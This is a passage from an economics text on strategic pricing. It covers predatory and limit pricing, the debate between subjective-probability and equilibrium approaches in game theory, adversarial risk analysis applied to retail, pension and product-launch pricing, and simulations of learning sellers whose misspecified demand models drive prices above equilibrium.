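An incumbent with private information may rationally cut its price to deter entry, so a court can't treat every price cut as ordinary competition, as it could if McGee were right. Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed in 1975 that courts should count a price as predatory if it is below marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. This test misses the harmful case in the limit-pricing example, where the high-cost incumbent wrongly keeps the entrant out by charging 6, well above its cost of 4. The low-cost incumbent's price of 4 is lower but harmless. To tell the two cases apart, a court would need to know the incumbent's cost and whether an informed entrant would have entered.

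A firm can also cut its price to signal to a rival already in the market that its costs are low and that the rival should leave. Bagwell and Wolinsky note that in a separating equilibrium this benefits buyers, since the rival leaves only if it would have left with full information. But firms that expect such price cuts may never enter, which can make buyers worse off overall.

If the incumbent is protecting a reputation, the court has to look at other markets. A chain that fights in town 1 recovers its losses in towns 2 to 11, and may never recover them in town 1. Predation can also work without driving the rival out. Milgrom and Roberts note that it is enough if the predator usually keeps entrants from earning as much as they could elsewhere. They suggest that this may be why Procter & Gamble didn't take its Folger's coffee into the New York market after fierce price wars with Maxwell House.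 They also mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against new competitors, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants. Where a reputation works best, as in the first 11 towns, there is no price war for the court to investigate.

Under Rosenthal's approach, a court would consider how the incumbent expected a price war to affect later entrants. The incumbent's internal forecasts would be relevant evidence of its motive, even if they were mistaken.

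*Predatory Pricing*, a study of strategic theory and legal policy, discusses reputation and cost signalling and considers how to prove a reputation strategy. Under its proposed approach, a plaintiff would first have to show a market structure that makes predation feasible, a predatory scheme, probable recovery of the losses, and a price below cost. The incumbent could then defend itself on grounds of efficiency. Requiring a price below cost would protect many honest price cuts, but it would also clear the high-cost incumbent that kept its rival out by charging 6.

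## The dispute over replacing equilibrium with a firm's own probabilities

Rosenthal's chain store could use its own estimate of how later entrants would react to decide whether to fight. In 1982 the journal *Management Science* published a debate about whether players in any game could rely on such estimates instead of equilibrium.

### The exchange

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, start from the subjective view of probability, in which a probability is one person's degree of belief and two people can differ without either being irrational. On this view, a firm should put probabilities on the prices its rival might charge and then choose the price with the highest expected profit. According to the summary in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), they argue that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines what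 those probabilities should be. They treat the rival's rationality, and its belief about the firm's rationality, as empirical questions, just like the rival's aims and other beliefs, and hold that the firm should use whatever evidence it has.

In the running example, firm 1 may also have views about what firm 2 thinks of it. If the firms compete only once, those views affect firm 1's best price only through the average price it expects firm 2 to charge. Both firms can follow this advice without reaching an equilibrium. If costs are zero, firm 1 expects firm 2 to charge 6 on average, and firm 2 expects firm 1 to charge 3 on average, then firm 1 charges 4.5 and firm 2 charges 3.75. Both forecasts are wrong, but each firm has maximised its expected profit.

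Kadane and Larkey add that the number of players matters less in this approach than in conventional game theory, while whether play is repeated matters more. A firm with ten rivals needs ten forecasts, but it does the same calculation. If the firms compete repeatedly, today's price may change what rivals charge later, so the firm has to forecast their reaction to each price it might choose.

They also complain that the search for "solution concepts" such as Nash equilibrium tends to blur the difference between advising players and predicting what they will do. The complaint is fair, but the same difference limits their own proposal. An adviser to firm 1 can work with firm 1's forecast, whereas an economist predicting both prices has to know or assume what both firms expect.

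Harsanyi, who had introduced types and the common prior fifteen years earlier, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He described solution concepts as attempts to define rational action in a game where all players expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting these concepts throws away "an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players don't expect complete rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

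This information can be valuable. In the running example with zero costs, a firm that knows firm 2 is rational can rule out any price above 6, and a few more steps of the same reasoning bring the forecast close to 4. A firm that knew all this and still gave a 20% chance to a price of 9 would be ignoring evidence. But Kadane and Larkey's approach doesn't require this, since the firm can take the evidence into account when it chooses its probabilities.

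The information is also not always enough to produce an equilibrium. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) starts from rationalizability because that is what the basic decision-theoretic analysis of a game implies. With identical products, every price at or above cost is rationalizable, so Harsanyi would need a further assumption to get Bertrand's result. His more modest point, that game theory can help in forming expectations, is easier to defend. A firm entering a new market may have no record of its rival's prices, and the equilibrium price is then a sensible first guess.

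The argument continued into 1983, after Kadane and Larkey's reply and Harsanyi's rejoinder. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, approached it from the theory of bidding. He proposed modeling competitors as influenced by both rational analysis and other factors, and described two such models. In the running example, a model of this general kind might have firm 2 move halfway from a habitual price of 6 to the equilibrium price of 4. Firm 1 would then expect a price of 5 and charge 4.25. How far firm 2 moves would have to be estimated from data, so a compromise like this still depends on evidence about the particular rival.

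Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, brought in results from bargaining experiments of that period, in which outcomes differed systematically from the theory's predictions. One hypothesis was that the outcomes depended on what the bargainers expected of each other. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but treated their differences as important to managers. In December 1983 Kadane and Larkey published *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, with a comment by Shubik (1983).

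### Pricing from a chain of beliefs

A firm can accept Harsanyi's point about rationality without assuming a common prior. If firm 1 thinks firm 2 is also choosing a best response, it can replace its forecast of firm 2's price with the two things that price depends on, firm 2's cost and firm 2's forecast of firm 1's price. Repeating the substitution without end gives

p1 = 4 + c1/2
+ 1/8 × (what firm 1 thinks c2 is)
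+ 1/32 × (what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks c1 is)
+ 1/128 × (what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks c2 is) + …

where "thinks" refers to an average. Each belief has a quarter of the weight of the one before. Weinstein and Yildiz derive a similar series for two firms that choose quantities and are unsure about demand. There each weight is half the previous one and the signs alternate, because a firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more.

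Suppose each firm's cost is either 0 or 4. Firm 1's cost is 0, and it expects firm 2's to be 2 on average. But it thinks firm 2 has been misled by an old newspaper report and is sure that firm 1's cost is 4. These views repeat up the chain, so the expected costs alternate between 2 and 4. Firm 1 then charges

4 + 2/8 + 4/32 + 2/128 + 4/512 + … = 4.40.

With the common prior used earlier, in which each cost is equally likely to be 0 or 4, firm 1 would charge 4.33. No common prior fits the newspaper story, because under a common prior firm 1 could not believe that firm 2 was certain of something firm 1 knows to be false. An outsider couldn't tell this from firm 1's price of 4.40, because firm 1 would also charge 4.40 under a common prior in which its own cost was equally likely to be 0 or 8 and firm 2's cost averaged 2.

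Firm 1 could stop forming beliefs at some point in the chain and use 2, the middle of the range, for everything further along. The table compares the resulting prices with the 4.40 it would charge if it used the whole chain. The last two columns give the worst cases for any beliefs about costs between 0 and 4.

| What firm 1 estimates | Its price in the example | Largest possible error in price | Largest loss of expected profit |
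|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own cost | 4.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Firm 2's cost | 4.33 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| Firm 2's cost, and what firm 2 thinks firm 1's cost is | 4.40 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Firm 1 expects to earn about 38.7 in this example, so it can safely stop after estimating firm 2's cost. It would lose more by being wrong about firm 2's rationality. If firm 2 charges 8 out of habit, firm 1 should charge 5, and charging 4.40 instead costs it 0.72. In this market, then, whether the rival is rational, which Kadane and Larkey insist on checking, matters more than whether the firms share a prior.

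The chain has to be longer when buyers switch more readily. In the earlier variant with ten times as much switching, each belief has about 0.45 times the weight of the one before, so firm 1 needs three more beliefs, rather than the two needed here, to cut the largest error to a tenth of its size. Weinstein and Yildiz show that the number of beliefs needed rises only with the logarithm of the precision required, though they warn that it may still be too high to be practical. When doubts grow along the chain, as they did for four firms choosing quantities, stopping early can give a very different answer.

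An endless chain can also have a short description. The one in the example needs only three entries:

- Firm 1 as it really is, with a cost of 0. It thinks it faces the firm 2 described next.
- Firm 2 as firm 1 imagines it, with an average cost of 2. It thinks it faces the firm 1 described next.
- Firm 1 as that firm 2 imagines it, with a cost of 4. It thinks it faces the same firm 2.

The imagined firm 1 charges 6.40 and the imagined firm 2 charges 5.60 on average, so the real firm 1 charges 3 + 5.60/4 = 4.40. In 2010, Antos and Pfeffer proposed a general way to draw such descriptions as a graph, for games without a common prior.

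*Games of incomplete information without common knowledge priors* (Sákovics, 2001) assumes instead that players' chains of beliefs really are finite. In one version, each player believes that its opponent's chain is one layer shorter than its own. A firm with beliefs about its rival's cost, and about what the rival believes the firm's cost to be, would think that the rival has beliefs only about costs, not about the firm's beliefs. This resembles level-k reasoning. Sákovics proposes a solution concept, Mirage Equilibrium, for players whose beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

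Economists can also keep Bayesian equilibrium and drop only the common prior. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that such equilibria exist under broad conditions even when players' beliefs are mutually inconsistent. But each firm must still respond to the other's actual pricing rule, a requirement that Kadane and Larkey thought a firm could do without.

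### Whether rational firms can start from different probabilities

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to derive equilibrium from the Bayesian view itself. He conceded that the usual case for Nash equilibrium will sound to many like "a plain old circular argument", since each player plays its part only because it expects the others to play theirs. He then proved that if players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff, their choices form a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of choices. Each player learns only its own part of the combination drawn and can't gain by departing from it.

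Aumann illustrates this with a version of Chicken. Each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which somebody yields, each with equal probability, and tells each player only that player's own move. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm. Yielding is worth 4 on average and standing firm 3.5, so the player obeys. A player told to stand firm knows the other will yield, and obeys too. Each gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium in which they randomise independently. In the running example with known costs, correlation makes no difference, because 4 is the only rationalizable price.

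Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that probabilities are not personal in the way tastes are, since people ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking. He sees no rational basis for people who have always had exactly the same information to hold different probabilities. He also points out that the theory predicts very little without a common prior. In his example, whatever one player wins the other loses, yet each maximises its expected payoff and expects to win 3. But a theorist's need for sharp predictions is no reason for a firm to adopt its rival's probabilities. His principle is also hard to apply to two firms whose managers have had different careers, since they may never have had the same information.

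Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, answer Kadane and Larkey more directly by deriving the common prior from how players bet. They imagine that an observer offers the players bets. In the running example with zero costs, suppose each firm can charge only 4 or 6. If firm 1 chooses 6, its choice implies that it prefers the profit from 6 to the profit from 4, so it should accept a bet that pays it the first in exchange for the second. If both firms charge 6, firm 1 earns 36 but would have earned 40 by charging 4, so it pays the observer 4. Firm 2 also pays 4. If only one firm charges 6, that firm pays 8, so the observer can never lose.

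An outcome is "jointly coherent" if no such set of bets lets the observer win when that outcome occurs without risking a loss if another occurs. Nau and McCardle prove that these are exactly the outcomes with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid all other outcomes therefore act as if they had a common prior, even though nobody assumed one.

This requirement is stricter than common knowledge of rationality, and it makes a large difference when products are identical. If costs are zero and prices are in whole cents, the only jointly coherent outcomes are that both firms charge 0 or both charge one cent. If a correlated equilibrium included any higher price, a firm told to charge the highest one would do better to undercut. Joint coherence therefore restores Bertrand's result to within a cent, because it rules out cases in which each firm expects to outguess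 the other.

The weak point is that the requirement applies to the firms as a group. Suppose firm 1 thinks steel prices have an 80% chance of rising, and firm 2 thinks the chance is 40%. The observer sells firm 1 a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if prices rise, and buys an identical ticket from firm 2 for 0.50. The observer keeps 0.20 whatever happens, but each firm expects to gain 0.10. A firm has good reason to avoid a certain loss of its own, but not a certain loss to the two firms combined. Kadane and Larkey were advising a single player, so this argument doesn't show that their advice is irrational.

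*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau 1992) extends the result to games with private information. If players reveal their probabilities and payoffs by accepting bets, and leave an outsider no way to make a sure profit, they act as if they had a common prior and were in a Bayesian equilibrium, except that their choices may be correlated. But a firm might refuse to bet because its bets could reveal its costs. Nau and McCardle recognise a similar problem with asking players to state their probabilities before play.

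The argument is most convincing for costs that firms can bet on. Firms that disagree about fuel prices can trade in a futures market until none wants to trade further at the going price. No such market exists for what firm 2's managers believe about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 has to make its own estimate. Adversarial risk analysis is meant to organise that task.

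## Adversarial risk analysis applied to pricing

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for advising one party in a contest. The adviser forecasts an opponent's choice by working through the opponent's decision problem, using probabilities for whatever the adviser doesn't know. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) named counterterrorism and corporate competition as the applications that had led to such methods. Most work since has been about security, and the method was applied to pricing later.

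Adversarial risk analysis puts Kadane and Larkey's advice into practice. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), nobody had previously offered a formal procedure for turning what a player knows about an opponent into probabilities for the opponent's actions. The paper divides the player's uncertainty into three parts. For a firm setting a price, "aleatory" uncertainty is about what happens once both prices are set, such as whether a customer buys. "Epistemic" uncertainty is about the rival's costs, aims and beliefs. "Concept" uncertainty is about how the rival makes its decision. The rival might calculate an equilibrium, respond to a guess about the firm's price, or just add a fixed markup to its costs.

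Suppose firm 1 in the running example has a cost of 0. It thinks firm 2's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, and that firm 2 expects firm 1 to charge between 4 and 6. Firm 1 draws a cost and an expected price at random from these ranges, works out firm 2's best response, and repeats this many times. The resulting prices lie between 4 and 6.5 and average 5.25. If firm 1 also thinks there is a 20% chance that firm 2 will stay at 6 out of habit, the average rises to 5.4, and firm 1 should charge 3 + 5.4/4 = 4.35.

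A firm that agrees with Harsanyi can use the same method. If it is sure that its rival will calculate an equilibrium, it can calculate that equilibrium too and use it as its forecast. Banks and colleagues find that in an auction with two bidders, this gives the same bid as Bayesian equilibrium. With three or more bidders, the bids may differ, because one bidder can expect a second to bid high while believing that the third expects the second to bid low.

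In this example, firm 1's best price depends only on the average of firm 2's possible prices, so it didn't really need the simulation. When products are nearly identical, the whole distribution matters, because a small price difference can decide who makes the sale.

### The firm, the customer and the rival

In *Personalized Pricing Decisions Through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, García Rasines, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) apply the method to a firm that quotes a price to one customer, who will buy from either that firm or a competitor. They describe this as one of the first uses of the method in business competition. Their model has three linked decision problems, which are easiest to follow with a single rival.

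The firm chooses the price p1 that maximises its expected utility,

ψ1(p1) = Σk ∫∫ u1(p1, k, s) q1(s | k) q1(k | p1, p2) q1(p2) ds dp2.

Here k is the seller the customer chooses, s covers other things that affect the outcome, such as delivery time, and u1 is the firm's utility. The q1 terms are the firm's own probabilities for s given the customer's choice, for that choice given the two prices, and for the rival's price. The firm can assess the first using ordinary risk analysis. The other two depend on other people's decisions, so the firm derives them from the customer's and the rival's decision problems.

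The customer buys from whichever seller offers the higher expected utility. The firm doesn't know the customer's tastes or beliefs, so it treats them as random. Let H(p1, p2) be the customer's expected utility from buying from the firm minus that from buying from the rival. The probability of a sale is then

q1(k = 1 | p1, p2) = Pr(H(p1, p2) ≥ 0).

The rival has a problem like the firm's own, with a utility u2 and probabilities q2 that the firm doesn't know. The firm replaces them with random versions, U2 and Q2, so the rival's expected utility Ψ2(p2) and its best price P2* become random too. The forecast of the rival's price is the distribution of P2*:

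Pr(rival charges at most p2) = Pr(P2* ≤ p2).

A computer produces this forecast, and then the firm's price, in four steps:

1. Draw one possible version of the rival: its aims, its costs and what it believes about the customer and about the firm's price.
2. Find the price that is best for that version of the rival.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, and use the frequencies of the resulting prices as the forecast.
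4. Average the firm's utility over the forecast for each price it could charge, and choose the price with the highest average.

In level-k terms, the firm is at level 2. It assumes that its rival chooses the best price given what the rival believes about the firm's price, and it specifies that belief directly. It could instead derive the belief by modelling what the rival thinks of the firm's reasoning, and so on through higher levels. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when the firm has no more information to use, and representing the remaining unknown belief with a distribution that assumes as little as possible. Each extra level requires another set of utilities and probabilities, and they warn that even the simpler versions take significant effort.

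### The retail example

García Rasines and colleagues first apply the model to a retailer whose sales have fallen below forecast. The two retailers' products are so similar that the customer considers only price, and s drops out. The chance that the customer buys from retailer 1 is

1 − Φ((p1 − p2)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is close to zero, the customer always takes the lower price. Retailer 1 doesn't know σ and gives σ² an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. Averaging over it replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which makes large departures from the lower price more likely.

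Let c1 and c2 be the retailers' costs. Retailer 1 maximises (p1 − c1) times its average chance of a sale over the forecast of p2. The rival likewise maximises (p2 − c2) times its own average chance of a sale, over the prices it expects from retailer 1. Retailer 1 has to say what those expected prices are, and it uses the density

(n + 1)(p1 − c1)^n / (m − c1)^(n + 1)

for prices between its cost c1 and an upper limit m. The example sets n at 2 and m at 50, so the rival expects prices towards the top of the range. Both costs are 5, both retailers start at a price of 40, and retailer 1 considers prices from 5 to 50 in steps of 0.5.

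The last column below multiplies the margin by the chance of a sale.

| What retailer 1 knows | Price it should charge | Chance of a sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will charge 30, and the customer takes the lower price | 29.5 | Nearly 100% | 24.5 |
| The rival will charge 30, but the customer is unpredictable | 26 | 88% | 18.5 |
| Neither the rival's price nor the customer's choice | 21 | 63% | 10.1 |

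The retailer lowers its price because the customer may not notice a small saving, and lowers it further when it doesn't know the offer it has to beat. García Rasines and colleagues conclude that precise information about the other parties is valuable.

### Is 29.5 the price under common knowledge?

The first row is meant to represent standard game theory, and later rows relax its assumptions about common knowledge. But the rival's price of 30 is assumed rather than derived from a game. The retailers have equal costs of 5 and the customer takes the lower price, so this is Bertrand competition. If the retailers split ties evenly and can set prices only in steps of 0.5, their equilibrium price is between 5 and 6.

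Making the customer unpredictable has little effect on this result. With the customer model from the third case, a retailer that matches its rival's price has a 50% chance of a sale, and a small price increase lowers that chance at a rate of 0.375 per unit of price. The equilibrium margin is therefore 0.5/0.375, or 1.33, and both retailers would charge about 6.3 if all this were common knowledge. Dropping common knowledge raises the price from 6.3 to 21, although the comparison in the table makes it look like a fall from 29.5.

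This doesn't make 21 bad advice, because a retailer whose rival has been charging 40 has little reason to expect a price of 6 next week. The first row shows the best response to a price the retailer already knows. It is a useful benchmark for the value of information, but it isn't evidence for or against equilibrium.

The gap between 21 and 6.3 comes largely from where the reasoning stops. In the running example, firm 1 would lose little by stopping early. When products are nearly identical, the effect of an early assumption lasts much longer. If the customer always takes the lower price and each step of reasoning undercuts the last by 0.5, it takes 49 steps to get from 30 to 5.5. Retailer 1 takes only two steps, starting from a belief that gives more weight to high prices.

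The method also won't recommend Bertrand's price for a more general reason. That price is weakly dominated, and Banks and colleagues state that a player who assigns positive probability to every action the opponent could take never chooses a dominated action.

### What uncertainty does to the price

The drop from 26 to 21 is hard to interpret because the forecast of the rival's price may have changed along with the uncertainty about it. In the first two cases, the rival was certain to charge 30. In the third, the customer buys the cheaper product 98% of the time if the prices differ by 3. Retailer 1 has only a 63% chance of a sale at 21, so it must think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will charge less than 24. García Rasines and colleagues don't report the forecast, so a reader can't tell how much of the price cut is due to doubt about the rival's price and how much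 to expecting a lower one.

In a simpler calculation that separates the two, retailer 1's cost is still 5, the customer always takes the lower price, and the rival's price is equally likely to be anywhere in a range centered on 30.

| Rival's price | Best price for retailer 1 | Chance of a sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 | Just under 30 | 100% | Almost 25 |
| 25 to 35 | 25 | 100% | 20 |
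| 20 to 40 | 22.5 | 87.5% | 15.3 |
| 10 to 50 | 27.5 | 56% | 12.7 |
| 5 to 55 | 30 | 50% | 12.5 |

So doubt about the rival's price can by itself produce a price cut as large as the one in the retail example, but it doesn't always lower the price. When the range of possible rival prices is moderate, retailer 1 gives up some margin to be fairly sure of the sale. With a wide range, it would have to cut its price too far to be that sure, so it does better to keep its margin and accept that it will often lose the sale. The average forecast is the same in every row, so a firm in this kind of market needs the full distribution to choose its price. Expected profit falls steadily down the table, so García Rasines and colleagues are right that knowing the rival's price would be worth a good deal.

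### Pension funds

The second application in the same work is a bank branch that offers a customer a fixed yearly return on a pension fund. A higher return acts like a lower price: the customer is more likely to accept, but the bank keeps less. If the bank earns a rate z on the customer's capital x and offers a return h, it maximises

u1((z − h)x) × p(h | y),

where p(h | y) is the chance that a customer with characteristics y accepts.

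To estimate that chance, the bank models what the customer would get from each fund. The customer has €30,000 and must stay for eight years or pay a penalty of 80% of the accumulated bonus. The bank thinks there is a 15% chance that the customer leaves after one year and a 70% chance that they stay for the full term. It doesn't know exactly how risk-averse the customer is, so it draws a value, compares the customer's expected utility from its own offer with that from the rival's, and repeats this with new draws.

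The bank earns 7% and can offer between 2.5% and 7%. Against one rival, its best offer is 4.5%, which has a 55% chance of acceptance.

A customer's characteristics affect the bank's best offer because the rival may respond to them. If the bank expects its rival to make better offers to customers with high scores, which are based on things like income and credit history, it should offer those customers 5% and low-score customers 4%. High-score customers would still have only a 35% chance of accepting, compared with 65% for low-score customers.

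The bank's best offer also rises with the number of rivals, from 5% against two to 6% against five or ten. An offer of 6% beats any single rival about 90% of the time, but it beats all five rivals only 59% of the time and all ten only 34%. The bank's expected gain against ten rivals is about a quarter of its expected gain against one.

The model describes the customer in much more detail than the competition. The bank assigns probabilities directly to the returns a rival might offer, rather than deriving them from the rival's costs or beliefs. The different offers for high and low scores also follow from an assumption about how the rival treats the two groups. The case shows well how to turn a forecast into an offer, but the bank would have to get the forecast from another source.

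### Launching a product

Arce, Das and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Supporting product launching decisions with adversarial risk analysis*, extend the approach to a software company that must choose a launch date as well as a price. Longer testing removes more bugs and saves on repairs after release, but it costs money and makes buyers wait. The company competes with two rivals for 1,000 buyers, who care about price, launch date and quality. It can launch on any day up to day 2,000, at a price between 3,000 and 15,000.

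At first the company assumes that its rivals are equally likely to pick any date and any price in the range. Under this assumption, its best plan is to launch on day 283 at a price of 8,333, which gives it a 44% chance of winning each buyer and an expected profit of about 2.84 million. A different search method gave day 356 and a price of 8,162, with nearly the same profit, so the company doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

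When the company instead assumes that its rivals also pursue profit, its best price falls to 7,000 and its expected profit to 2.28 million. Arce and colleagues make the probability that a rival chooses a plan proportional to the plan's expected utility, so a rival is twice as likely to choose a plan with twice the expected utility. This allows for mistakes, but it also gives mediocre plans a lot of probability. The company can also use what it knows about a particular competitor. If one of them is known for launching early and cheaply, the company should launch as late as possible with a better product.

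Assumptions about buyers matter more than whether the rivals are strategic. With random rivals, raising the buyers' risk-aversion coefficient from 1 to 8 lowers the best price from 15,000 to 8,091 and moves the best launch date from the last day allowed to day 242. Arce and colleagues conclude that entering early is important, but their figures support this only if buyers are sufficiently risk-averse. A company using this model should probably research its customers before it spends much on studying its rivals' reasoning.

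In another case, buyers can purchase several products within a budget, as people do with video games. The company's best plan is then to launch on day 101 at a price of 9,303. Buyers are now much more likely to choose a product that offers more for its price, and this outweighs the cost of fixing more bugs later.

### Remanufacturing and auctions

Remanufacturers restore used products and sell them in competition with the original maker. The classical model treats the original maker as a leader that sets its price knowing how remanufacturers will price later. *Application of Adversarial Risk Analysis Model in Pricing Strategies with Remanufacturing* (Deng and Ma, 2015) drops this assumption because remanufacturers have grown strong enough that the original maker can no longer count on knowing their strategy. *Pricing Strategies in the Remanufacturing Market for the Uncertain Market Size*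 (Deng and Yang, 2016) also treats the size of the later market as uncertain.

The choice between adversarial risk analysis and Bayesian equilibrium may matter less in such markets than when firms price simultaneously. Banks and colleagues show that the two methods recommend the same action if one player moves first, the other sees that move before responding, and both methods use the same probabilities. The follower doesn't need to guess what the leader will do, so neither player has to reason about endless layers of beliefs about beliefs. An original maker whose price is public would then gain from accounting for its uncertainty with either method.

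Researchers have applied adversarial risk analysis more to auctions than to pricing. An auction is the pricing problem in reverse, since the highest bid wins and a bidder wants to pay as little as possible. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks illustrated the general method with a simple sealed-bid auction and also critiqued the common prior.

In an example from Banks and colleagues, a bidder values a rare book at $175. She thinks her opponent's value is most likely about $170 and certainly between $140 and $200. She also thinks he has a particular view of how she bids, and his best response to it is to bid 90% of his value. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, with $153 the most likely. Maximising her expected profit gives a bid of about $156 and an average gain of $11.50. (The overview gives her bid as $161.67, which would earn her only about $10.30 on the same assumptions.)

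*Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Ejaz, Joshi and Joe, 2020) adds reserve prices, wealth and attitudes to risk. In its example, a bidder values an item at $150 and faces an opponent who doesn't reason about her bid. If she is risk-neutral, she should bid $88, which gives her a 41.5% chance of winning. If she is moderately risk-averse, she should bid $108, which raises her chance to 55%. For a seller, the equivalent of bidding more is charging a lower price.

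They also want richer bidders to bid more for ordinary goods, whereas richer bidders bid less under an earlier formula. They therefore use a rule that makes bidders more risk-averse as their wealth increases. Under this rule, raising the moderately cautious bidder's wealth from $150 to $200 increases her bid from $108 to $114. This increase follows from the rule, so it isn't independent evidence for the rule.

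### How to tell whether the method works

As a sanity check, García Rasines and colleagues note that a higher price reduces the chance of a sale in all three retail cases, and that expected profit first rises and then falls as the price increases, but almost any reasonable pricing model would pass this check. Their retail case uses generic units and their pension case uses typical Spanish figures, while Arce and colleagues use illustrative costs and bug rates. Neither paper compares its forecasts with the prices rivals later charged, or its recommended prices with what firms later earned.

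The forecasts are the easiest part to test. A firm could write down its probabilities for a rival's next price before the rival announces it, and score them over many products and weeks. The forecasts should beat simpler ones based on the rival's last price, the historical spread of its prices, or the equilibrium price, as well as a manager's direct guess. Arce and colleagues say that working through a competitor's problem tends to improve forecasts of its behavior. A pricing firm could check this by asking some managers to forecast the rival's price directly and others to estimate the rival's costs and beliefs.

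With personalized prices, a firm may never see its rival's quote, but it sees whether the customer bought, so it can check the model's predictions against sales. If the model gives each of 100 customers a 63% chance of buying, about 63 should buy. The standard error is about five percentage points, small enough to tell 63% from 50%.

The retail example would fail this test if both retailers used the method. They have the same costs and starting prices, so with the same assumptions both would charge 21 and expect to win the customer 63% of the time. Each would win only half the time and earn 8 on average instead of the expected 10.1, and either could do better by charging slightly less. A firm that recorded its results would notice the error and revise its forecast, but the published model covers a single decision and doesn't include this revision. Tests against a rival that never changes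 its behavior would therefore overstate how well the method performs once competitors start to use it.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee higher profits. In the running example, forecasting errors cost firm 1 so little that a much simpler method would earn it almost as much. A retailer could test whether the extra work is worthwhile by randomly assigning products or customers to prices from this method or its usual one, then comparing profits net of the cost of the analysis. García Rasines and colleagues consider the method especially useful when a firm has little data about its competitors, but in those cases the test would take longest to give a clear result.

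## Simulations of sellers who learn without knowing rivals' payoffs

A firm that knows too little about its rivals to forecast their prices can still try some prices and keep the ones that work. Researchers study such firms by simulating sellers that each follow a learning rule and compete for many rounds. The sellers know only what the design lets them see, but the researchers know the true demand and costs, so they can compare the final prices with the equilibrium. In the running example with zero costs, the benchmarks are the equilibrium price of 4 and the price of 6 that maximises the firms' joint profit.

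### Demand curves that leave out the rival

In a 1975 model by Alan Kirman, two sellers don't realise, through ignorance or inertia, that their sales depend on each other's actions. *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) summarises his result, which is that the sellers' beliefs can lead them away from the full-information equilibrium and that where they end up can depend on where they start. In the pricing version, each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right, adds the new observation and fits the line again. Kirman defended leaving the rivals out by arguing that collecting every price in a large market takes too much effort.

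Suppose each firm's line implies that it loses B buyers whenever it raises its price by 1. With zero costs, the firm is content with a price p when its sales equal B times p. If both firms charge p, each sells 12 − p, so prices can settle at

p = 12/(1 + B).

The true value of B, with the rival's price held fixed, is 2, which gives the equilibrium price of 4. But if the two prices have always moved together, each firm has only seen its sales fall by 1 when its price rose by 1, so it takes B to be 1 and charges 6. In both cases the line correctly predicts the firm's sales at the price it charges, so the firm's new data give it no reason to change. Kirman commented in 1983 that "the model learns from the agents". *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules* (Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra, 2012) calls such an outcome a "self-sustaining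 equilibrium", a term from later work by Kirman and a co-author.

Some in revenue management had conjectured that a firm could safely leave its rivals out of its model, because data collected in a competitive market would already reflect the competition. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) tested this idea for two sellers in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. Depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand, prices converged to the Nash equilibrium, the cooperative price, or one of many other limits determined by the starting point. Sellers whose models wrongly omitted their rivals could earn more than at the Nash equilibrium.

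These results leave open which of the many possible prices to expect. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, answer this for firms that first try random prices independently of each other and then charge whatever price is most profitable according to their fitted lines. Suppose both firms in the running example try prices around 3. Since their random prices are unrelated, each correctly estimates B as 2, and its line is q = 15 − 2p. Both raise their price to 3.75 and expect to sell 7.5 units, but each sells 8.25 because the other has raised its price too. Each concludes that its buyers are less sensitive to price than it thought, so it raises its price again, and again sells more than it expected.

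If they start around 5, both first cut their price to 4.25. Each wins fewer buyers than it expected, again because the other cut its price too, and concludes that price cuts are unprofitable. Both then raise their prices back to 5 and keep them there, because more observations at a firm's average price don't change the slope of its line.

Baek and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the early experiments are small and firms follow their lines for a long time, prices that start at a common average between the equilibrium and joint-profit prices stay there. If the common average starts below the equilibrium price, prices rise to the joint-profit price (or to the highest price allowed, if that is lower). Larger early experiments keep prices closer to equilibrium, because they give each firm more data in which its own price moved and its rival's didn't follow.

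Their simulated market with two firms is the running example in different units. Converted to those units, both firms began with 100 random prices averaging 3.96, and by round 10,000 about a quarter of the 2,500 runs were still near 4 while the rest were close to 6. So two markets with the same firms, demand and learning rule can end up with very different prices by chance. The firms' starting prices have to be fairly similar, though not necessarily equal. If one starts around 3 and the other around 5, the first wants to raise its price and the second wants to cut it, so their prices initially move in opposite directions.

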